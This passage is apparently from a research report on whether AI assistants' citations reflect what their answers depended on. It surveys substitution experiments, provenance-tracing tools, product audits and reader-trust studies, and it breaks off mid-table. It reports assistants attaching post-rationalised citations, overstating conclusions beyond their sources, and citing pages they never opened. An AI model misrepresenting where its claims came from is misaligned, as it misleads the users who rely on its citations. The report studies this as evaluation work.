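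Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that takes "Berlin" from the first document and cites it has cited faithfully. A model that already knew the answer and then looked for a document to support it would produce the same text, but its citation would be post-rationalised. If the model cited the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", a reader could at least notice the mistake.

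A post-rationalised citation does the worker no harm as long as the page supports the claim, but the page may change. If the minimum wage rises next April, an assistant that relies on the page will give the new rate, while one that relies on training memory may repeat £12.71 and link to a page that now shows a different figure. An assistant can also rely on the page and still make a claim that the page contradicts, for example by mistaking the £10.85 rate for the adult rate.

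Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that those citations can't reflect how the answer came about. Other systems give the model the passages first and have it cite them as it answers, so the answer may depend on the passages but doesn't have to. The researchers tested one such model, Cohere's Command R+, on real users' questions, with passages from Wikipedia. They took short phrases that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

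The model cited the other document for the phrase in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. A bare phrase at the end of a document doesn't support any claim, so the model seems to have chosen many citations by matching words. However, the 57% doesn't measure the share of claims that came from training memory, because the model could have read "Emperor penguin" in a genuine passage and then added the planted document as an extra citation.

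### Changing a fact and asking again

A more direct test of dependence is to change what the source says. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this in four steps:

1. Find a value, usually a date, that appears both in the model's answer and in the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the same question again.
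4. If the new answer gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, count it as coming from training memory.

The researchers left out cases where the value also appeared in the question, and discarded answers that gave neither the original value nor the altered one. To test the records claim this way, the company would change "six years" to "eight years" on its copy of the page. If the assistant still answered "six years" and cited the page, the claim would count as coming from memory.

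In one case, the researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model still answered with the correct date, 1037, but cited two passages that now gave 1866. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date. A "retrieved text" label on the iPhone answer would be accurate, even though the answer is obviously wrong.

Substitution works better than deleting the page because it makes the model choose between two values. Deletion may leave the answer unchanged if the model has also memorized the fact.

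### How often the original value came back

The researchers tested one Llama model and five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, on 800 factual questions with five passages each. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims classified | From memory | Rate | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
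| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Most claims therefore came from the passages. But the four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

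Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they store more facts, although the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B versions are within the margin of error. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory nearly twice as often as the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
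|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a wildly wrong date, so the test partly measures how well models resist implausible sources. The smallest change tests dependence on the source most fairly, so the rates it produces are preferable. A test of the £12.71 rate claim would change the figure to something like £12.91, not £3.

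In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the passage's false value, gave the value it remembered and warned that the source looked wrong. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such answers are more useful to a reader than a single source label because they disclose both sources and the conflict between them.

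### How far to trust these rates

The test is sensitive to small editing mistakes. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be remembering it. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate also depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. It was 5.4% with none and 12.6% with four.

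Three people then judged 120 of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels. The majority agreed with the label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the people thought the answer came from memory, but the label attributed it to the passages. This was mostly because the model had repeated the false value while objecting to it. If the people were right, the published rates are too low.

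The test needs a number that it can change, and most of the numbers were dates. About 70% of answers to the main questions had a suitable number, but only 17% of answers to questions asking for long explanations did. Claims without numbers might behave differently. The researchers also discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the new answer gave neither value. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. Larger models know more, which might raise the rate, but companies train their assistants to use search results, which might lower it.

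### Why automatic checks miss it

Asking again for every claim would be slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a faster signal. They scored each method by how often it ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Entailment models, the usual automatic check of support, scored about 0.5. The researchers argue that no such check could do better, because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This is right for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their experimental result. In the experiment, the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory, yet the entailment model gave those claims slightly higher support scores on average than the claims that came from the passages. A better checker would catch a claim of 1037 that cites a passage giving 1866, but it would still miss a post-rationalised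 citation to an unedited page.

The best methods ran the model over the same answer with and without the passages and compared its predictions at the disputed figure. If the passages barely change the prediction, the figure probably came from the model's training. These methods averaged 0.79, but the researchers had specified which figure to examine. When the method had to search the whole answer for a suspicious figure, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

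Even 0.79 is too low to act on. Claims from memory are fairly rare, so on every model more than half of the claims the detector flagged were false alarms, however few were flagged. Flagging is still worthwhile if missing a claim from memory is much worse than raising a false alarm. But even when the researchers weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by no more than 7.4% for any other model.

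The problem is that the detector measures what the model learned in training, not what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when the passages were changed, its answer changed to match them in 191 of those cases. A detector that marked every such claim as "training memory" would therefore usually be wrong.

### When the source is a legal rule

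It is harder to show that a conclusion depends on its cited source than that a date does. An assistant might tell the worker that they are underpaid "under the National Minimum Wage Regulations", even though it would have reached the same conclusion whatever rule it named. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether legal verdicts change when the rule does. They gave seven open models the facts of a case and asked, for instance, whether those facts showed a violation of the right to private life. They then asked about the same facts under the ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

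Across four sets of legal tasks, the models named the correct rule in 67% to 100% of answers. When the rule or legal category changed, the answer changed in 30% to 77% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43% to 50% of cases about confidentiality agreements. When the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the answer changed in 0% to 22% of cases.

The models may have used the law even when their verdicts stayed the same, since the same facts can violate both rights or neither. In the precedent task, removing the name left the surrounding text in place, so a careful lawyer might also have given the same answer. A changed verdict doesn't prove that a model relied on the law either, since rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts on one set of human rights cases. Each comparison also used only about thirty cases per model. The results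 are a reason not to assume that a conclusion is based on the rule it names, but they don't give a reliable rate of failure.

### Which passages affected the answer

Sources that an answer doesn't cite can also influence it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that removes each retrieved passage in turn, generates the answer again and scores how much the words and citations change. In the paper's one worked example, a Qwen model with three billion parameters was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two passages it should have. But the system rated one of those two passages as having weak influence, and seven of the eight uncited passages as influential.

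The example is weaker than it sounds. The scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.97 over the ten passages, so even the "weak" passage must have scored about 0.65 or higher, which is still a large measured effect. The system sets its threshold at the middle score or above, so a passage can fall short only because others scored higher. It also counts a reworded answer as a changed one, even if the meaning is the same. Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions but turned off the removal test to save computing time, so they have no estimate of how common the pattern is. Uncited passages plausibly affect answers, so a label that names one page shouldn't imply that the others had no effect.

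Another approach is to look for the smallest amount of source text that produces the same answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, developed a method for this called BLIP while working with journalists who extract officers' names from police records dozens of pages long. BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In its simplest form, it gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives the original answer again. It then removes sentences for as long as the answer stays the same.

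On five sets of documents, BLIP kept 3% to 11% of the text as evidence, and finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. On questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the answer, it found exactly those rows at least 96% of the time. Eight people who used BLIP to check answers rated its evidence 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by an ordinary relevance search.

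A worker checking a claim in a forty-page contract would find these sentences more helpful than a link to the whole file. But sentences that are enough to produce an answer don't necessarily justify it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, someone asks when a paper was published, and the method can return an entry from the paper's reference list that happens to have the same year. Similarly, if someone asks for the average of the numbers one to five, the method might return only the number three.

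BLIP doesn't establish dependence either. The model could have used other sentences when it had the whole document. If it can already produce the answer from training, the method may keep deleting text until almost none is left. For the records claim, that would show that the model can produce "six years" without the page, but not whether it did so in the original answer.

### Tracing a claim to training data

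If a claim came from training memory, a fuller label would name the training documents behind it. One of the two main ways researchers look for these documents is with influence functions, which estimate how much each document contributed to an output, roughly by calculating how the output would change if the document had carried more or less weight in training. This comes close to measuring how much the output depends on each document, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider the calculations infeasible for models trained on trillions of words.

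OLMoTrace looks for identical wording in the training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, has made public. It finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in that data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation. Searching 3.2 billion documents takes about four and a half seconds because its developers sorted the text in advance, like the index of a book.

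When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page. Such a match helps the user check the fact, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as the cause of the output, or as evidence for it. If a model says that pay records must be kept "for at least six years", the search may match that phrase in documents about tax returns or prison sentences. The model may have learned the rule from a text that words it differently, which the search would miss.

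Small changes in wording can hide a close copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at finding the true source of snippets longer than 15 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many programs share.

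An outsider can't run any of these searches on a model whose training data is secret. The company that owns the data could, and it could accurately describe a match as "similar wording found in training data", but it would be wrong to call the matching document the source.

### Asking the model

A model might be able to report its sources even if outsiders can't trace them. The "Paris" experiment described earlier suggests that models have something to report, since their answers followed a trace left by the earlier computation. Afendulev and colleagues tested models' source reports using 155 simple facts, each with a one-sentence document. In most conditions, at least 92% of runs gave both the answer and the source that the researchers expected. These results may overstate accuracy, because when the document stated a fact that the model already knew, the researchers expected the model to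 name the document but had no independent evidence that the model had used it. They could also reverse nearly all the source reports of the two smaller models by adjusting stored internal values, without changing the answers.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models could tell their own words from the user's. The user either gave a pair of words or gave one word and asked the model to supply the other, so the right answer was always known. When asked about each pair straight away, all six open models recognised every word they had supplied. When asked after 10 or 20 pairs, with no feedback, they identified the user's words correctly 76% of the time but attributed most of their own words to the user, identifying only 38% correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

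In a long conversation, an assistant that made the same mistake could guess the worker's age and later label the guess "user input". The software already records who wrote each message, so it can supply that label instead of the model.

Models also have difficulty naming the sentences in a document that an answer came from. Lin and colleagues gave three commercial models a question, its answer and the numbered text, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. They then asked a model the question again, giving it only those sentences. The sentences GPT-4o chose were enough to reproduce the answer in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Some failures may only mean that the model left out a sentence of context, but a reader who relied on the model's list would still often have too little to check the answer.

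These three studies tested only open models and older commercial ones, so today's assistants may do better. None of the studies measured how accurately a model distinguishes retrieved text from training memory when both contain the same fact, which is when a provider would most need to rely on the model to identify the source.

### Labels from logs and labels from the model

A provider can generate some source labels without asking the model. Its software has the full text that went into the model, the requests that the model sent to other programs, and the times of each. For the payslip answer, that record goes this far:

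| Claim | What the software can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The payslip shows £480 for 40 hours | Both figures are in the uploaded file | Whether the model read the right boxes |
| The minimum wage is £12.71 | The model had a page with this figure before it answered | Whether the figure came from the page or from training memory |
| The pay comes to £12.00 an hour | The calculator returned 12.00 before the model answered | Whether the model used that result or did the division itself |
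| Employers must keep records for six years | No text given to the model contains this period, if that is so | Whether the model remembered the rule or made up a plausible number |
| The worker seems underpaid | No text given to the model states this conclusion | Which facts and assumptions the model relied on |

The payslip claim is the safest because the model is very unlikely to have learned this worker's pay in training. The hourly claim is nearly as safe because the calculator's result confirms the figure, even if the model didn't use that result.

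For the rate claim, the software can support the label "found in a retrieved page" but not "taken from a retrieved page". The weaker label is accurate even if the model wrote the rate from memory and added the citation afterwards, and it still leads the worker to the right page. To use the stronger label, a provider could have its software copy the figure from the page into the answer instead of letting the model write it. This would guarantee that prices, dates and quotations came from the cited page, but it wouldn't work for ordinary prose.

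The software can label the records claim "not looked up" if none of the retrieved pages contain the rule. Searching for the words "six years" isn't enough to establish this, because a page might word the same rule differently. An entailment model can recognize other wordings, but if it missed one, the label would be wrong. If a page does contain the rule, the software should use "found in a retrieved page" here too, even if the claim came from the model's training.

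The software needs the model's own account to tell whether the underpayment claim was inferred or remembered, since neither kind of claim appears in the text the model received. The software can check that the premises the model lists are in the payslip and on the government page, and that the conclusion follows from them. It can't check that the model reached the conclusion from those premises, so the label should present them as reasons for the conclusion, not as a record of how the model arrived at it.

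## What current assistants disclose

An assistant's software can log every page it fetches and every result its calculator returns, but users see only part of that record. Consumer products disclose their sources mostly through links to web pages. Independent researchers have tested these links extensively, but they used questions that a web search could answer, so their audits provide little evidence on how products mark uploaded files, saved memories or calculations.

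### What a citation points to

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) studied ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All four write a single answer and cite web pages within the text. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, do much the same. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google's links can also contain a few words from the cited page, which identify the passage Google meant to cite.

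Developers and researchers can sometimes see more about a claim's source than users can. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which gives software developers the position of the cited characters in a source document. An employment-advice app could use that position to highlight "£480" on the worker's payslip.

Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, differ in how much they disclose. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) contrasts two. Tongyi Deep Research, which is publicly available, provides its search queries, the pages it retrieved, its intermediate summaries and details of its reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Research provides only the URLs it visited and summaries of what it retrieved. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*,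 used logs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to see which cited pages each model had opened.

| Product | Date of evidence | Most precise thing a citation identifies | Shows which pages the system opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | May 2026 | A web page | Not reported |
| Google AI Overviews | March–April 2026 | A passage, for some links | Not reported |
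| Gemini Deep Research | June 2026 | A web page | Yes, as a list of addresses |
| Tongyi Deep Research | June 2026 | A web page | Yes, with searches and summaries |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | October 2026 | A web page | Yes, in the log |
| Anthropic's Citations API | 2025 | Characters in a document | Not reported |

"Not reported" means that the study didn't cover the point, so the product may still have the feature. The studies of Google's search tested AI Overviews but not AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

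A link at the end of a paragraph doesn't show how many of the preceding sentences it covers. To test research reports, Onweller and colleagues had to choose a rule, so their software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. If the citation applied only to the last sentence, this rule would count the earlier ones against the model. Readers also have to guess. In the payslip answer, a single link after the records claim could seem to cover the minimum wage, the division and the six-year rule. A labelling standard could remove the doubt by requiring assistants to mark where each citation's coverage begins and ends.

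### Text without a citation

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on uncited text. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions and examined 24,060 statements in the resulting overviews. About 18% were headings or conversational remarks. Of the rest, about 75% had citations and the others were factual statements without one.

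In the September sample, 327 of the 3,481 overviews had no citations, although every overview that Xu and colleagues collected in the spring had at least one. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport, while the health questions were often long. Questions that produced an uncited overview averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the others.

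Citations were also missing more often when a bad answer could do more harm. Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, and in 6.4% for low-risk ones. This pattern was weaker among short, single questions, where 5.8% of all overviews had no citations.

A reader can't tell whether an uncited statement came from the assistant's training data, an inference, or a page it failed to link. An overview without citations isn't necessarily worse. When Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, uncited overviews earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and cited ones earned 39.2%.

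### Audits of news answers

Early audits focused on news. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight AI search tools by researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

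The tools often guessed when they couldn't identify the article. They also invented links and cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations. However, the task was to identify a known article, which is different from citing sources for an answer.

BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) came closer to ordinary use. The EBU is an association of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part. In May and June 2025 they put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then assessed 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% and a significant sourcing problem in 31%:

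| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

These figures are shares of answers, so one bad citation could count against an answer whose other citations were sound. The category also included answers with no sources. In one case, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by quoting a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news. The link went to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, and the video contained none of the information in the answer.

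These figures are well over a year old, and the assistants were already improving. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of the answers it judged in an earlier round, which it ran on its own, and in 37% in this one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

A smaller British project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, has since tested some of the same qualities. Staff at the fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A worker asking about the minimum wage could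 easily be given an outdated rate, and a source label with the page's date would make the error easier to notice.

### Two audits of AI Overviews

The two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews reached very different figures for how often the cited pages support what the overview states.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Searches | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 health questions |
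| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Compared each claim with | Every readable page cited in the overview | Pages cited for that statement |
| Supported | 89.0% of claims | An estimated 56.7% of cited statements |

The fourth row is probably an important reason for the gap. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere. That is a reasonable test of whether an overview is faithful to its sources as a whole, but it is less useful for determining whether readers can check a claim by following its link, which a labelling rule would need to measure.

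The questions also differed in complexity. A trending search about a sports result is usually simpler than a description of someone's symptoms. In the health audit, sources supported 52% of cited statements for the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex, before any correction for the checker's errors.

Both teams used AI models as checkers. Agnoli and colleagues' model rated 47.1% of cited statements as supported, but it was stricter than human coders, who rated 67% of a 100-statement sample as supported, compared with the model's 54%. Correcting for this difference produced the 56.7% estimate, whose 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69% lies far below 89%.

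Xu and colleagues' checker matched human judgments on 98 of 100 test claims. They didn't collect the text of YouTube videos and social media posts, so they may have slightly underestimated the share of claims that were supported. Most of the 11% of claims that failed were missing from the cited text, and only 2.7% of all claims contradicted it.

A claim that doesn't appear in the cited sources can be dangerous. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, Google's overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

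### Citations in research reports

Research agents usually link to relevant pages, but the pages often don't support the specific facts they are cited for. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using an agent they had built. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic. The pages supported between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited facts.

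Letting a model search more made its citations less accurate. With GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% when the agent could make two tool calls, such as searches, to 17% when it could make 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine.

These low scores may partly reflect the rule that one citation covers all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Newer versions have also replaced most of the models in both tests.

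Singha Roy and colleagues tested more recent systems to see whether their reports' conclusions were stronger than the evidence in the sources. One report claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training AI on scattered data, when the sources showed only that it could reduce the problem. Such a claim could pass an ordinary check for source support because part of it is true.

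The researchers had one model search the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored each conclusion from 1 (accurate) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They treated a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. On the largest of their four sets of questions, the results were:

| System | Conclusions materially overstated |
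|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The percentages are rough, because a person who rescored a sample of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. Still, the differences between systems are large, and Gemini Deep Research came last on all four sets.

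### Citing pages without opening them

One possible reason for the overstatement is that the assistants did not open most of the documents they cited. In the logs, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from extracts in its search results, typically about 100 words long, which may have left out qualifications further down the page.

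Labelling a claim from one of these extracts as retrieved text would be accurate, but many readers would assume that the assistant had read the page. This matters for the payslip answer because an extract could give £12.71 and leave out the lower rate for younger workers. The software can distinguish a search extract from an opened page, so a rule could require a separate label for each.

Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the documents the models had cited and, separately, told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. Each change helped somewhat on its own. Together they cut material overstatement from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5, on a slightly smaller set of questions.

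### Which sources assistants cite

A citation can be accurate and still lead to a poor source. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for environmental questions.

That figure covers only the pages that the researchers could collect text from. They classified 19,154 pages and could not collect text from 27.1% of the addresses, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this field. The detector also makes mistakes, and a page written by AI may be correct.

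AI-written pages are still a problem for source labels. Suppose a payroll company publishes a page that a model wrote from its training memory, and an assistant takes the six-year rule from it. "Retrieved text" would be the right label, though perhaps nobody ever looked the rule up. A label marking the payroll company's page as AI-generated would warn the worker if the assistant passed it on.

Studies disagree about whether Google's overviews cite better sources than its ordinary results do. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, and the overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for first-page results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD, and less on government services and academic hospitals. The pages cited in the overviews did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality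 criteria, though the differences were small. Both results could be right, because the two studies covered different subjects, and one scored whole websites while the other examined individual pages.

The sources that assistants cite in answers about politics vary by country. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,200 answers to questions about Japanese and US politics from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0. Official party websites supplied 60% to 65% of the citations in answers about Japanese politics and 25% to 45% in answers about US politics. About 30% of citations went to sites where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs.

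Mochizuki and colleagues were interested in how easily someone could plant false information for an assistant to find, which is hard to do on a political party's own website. That website is also the best source for what the party promises, but a poor one for judging whether its policies worked. The label "retrieved text" alone hides this difference, so the label should also name the site.

Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, submitted 614 queries to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They work for companies and were mainly interested in how brands appear in answers. They found that the assistants rarely cited official sites directly and relied mostly on third parties. The sources also differed between the app and web versions of the same product, with only about half of the websites overlapping.

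An audit of one version may therefore not apply to another. Similarly, *Sources of Truth* (2026), which tested citations in mental health answers, notes that testing a model through developer access doesn't show what the public receives. A consumer product combines the model with other systems that find, select and cite sources.

### Whether the assistant used what it cited

The number of citations in an answer reveals little about how the assistant produced it. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) reports that, in answers to about 600 prompts, Perplexity cited an average of 16.4 sources per prompt, Google 12.1 and ChatGPT 6.9.

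The researchers also gave each cited page an influence score from 0 to 1, based on how often and how early the answer referred to it, how many paragraphs it appeared in, and how closely the wording matched. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, while those cited by Google and Perplexity averaged about 0.06. ChatGPT may make fuller use of the pages it cites, but a post-rationalised citation could also score highly, because a page chosen to agree with an answer will often share its wording. The researchers do not present the score as evidence that a page shaped the answer.

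Zhen and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the cited sources contributed nothing identifiable to the body of the answer. About 13% of the brand mentions in answers matched none of the sources cited at the time, and about 71% of contact details did not appear in the text the researchers had collected from the cited pages. Some of these details may have come from the model's training, and others from pages that the assistant retrieved but didn't list or from parts of a page that the researchers failed to collect.

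Agnoli and colleagues had the same difficulty with Google's overviews. They found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. This may be because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, wrote mainly from training memory, or because Google's system added matching citations afterwards. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right from the overviews and their links, and suggested comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

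None of these three teams could tell from a product's answer and citations whether a claim depended on the page beside it.

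## How source labels affect readers

A source label can change how much a reader trusts an answer, how well they separate true claims from false ones, and whether they check anything. Researchers have to measure these effects separately, because a label can raise trust without changing the other two. For the worker with the payslip, a label is useful only if it helps them reject a false claim or prompts them to check before they confront the employer.

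Trust is the easiest of the three to study because a rating scale is enough. To test whether a label helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, researchers must show them both kinds and compare how often they accept each. To study checking, researchers must record which sources people open.

### Citations raise trust even when they are random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to type in ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences, and the researchers' website added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

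Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the last two did not differ reliably. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added about 0.39 points. Random citations, which usually had nothing to do with the question, added about 0.13, a third as much. ChatGPT wrote each answer before the website searched for relevant pages, so even those pages did not influence the answers.

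*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and adult vaccines. Adding links raised participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education and was statistically reliable for only three of the nine topics.

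Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting. Some participants saw orange on passages where the AI was uncertain, and others also saw green on passages where it was confident. Both versions lowered trust in the answer, but orange alone lowered it more. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so their lower trust did not lead to more checking. Highlighting shows how confident the AI is but doesn't suggest what the reader should do. A label such as "not looked up" suggests checking the claim, but it might also lower trust without leading to more checking if readers treat it as a general warning.

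### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that sources can help. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the responses were wrong. Each response came with three links, a paragraph of supporting detail (which the researchers call an explanation), both or neither.

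| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The difference is negative in two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both, as would be expected if they only raised trust. But even with sources, about two thirds of participants accepted a wrong answer, and they were more confident in their final answers than participants who saw a wrong answer on its own.

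The links in this experiment were also unusually good. The researchers found that all the pages were real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often discover Theta's mistake. In ordinary use, an assistant may copy its mistake from the page it cites. For example, a worker who followed a link to the business-support page would find the same outdated three-year rule for pay records, which would appear to confirm the assistant's answer.

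How readers see the evidence also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw another model's explanation of why each fact was right or wrong.

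| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
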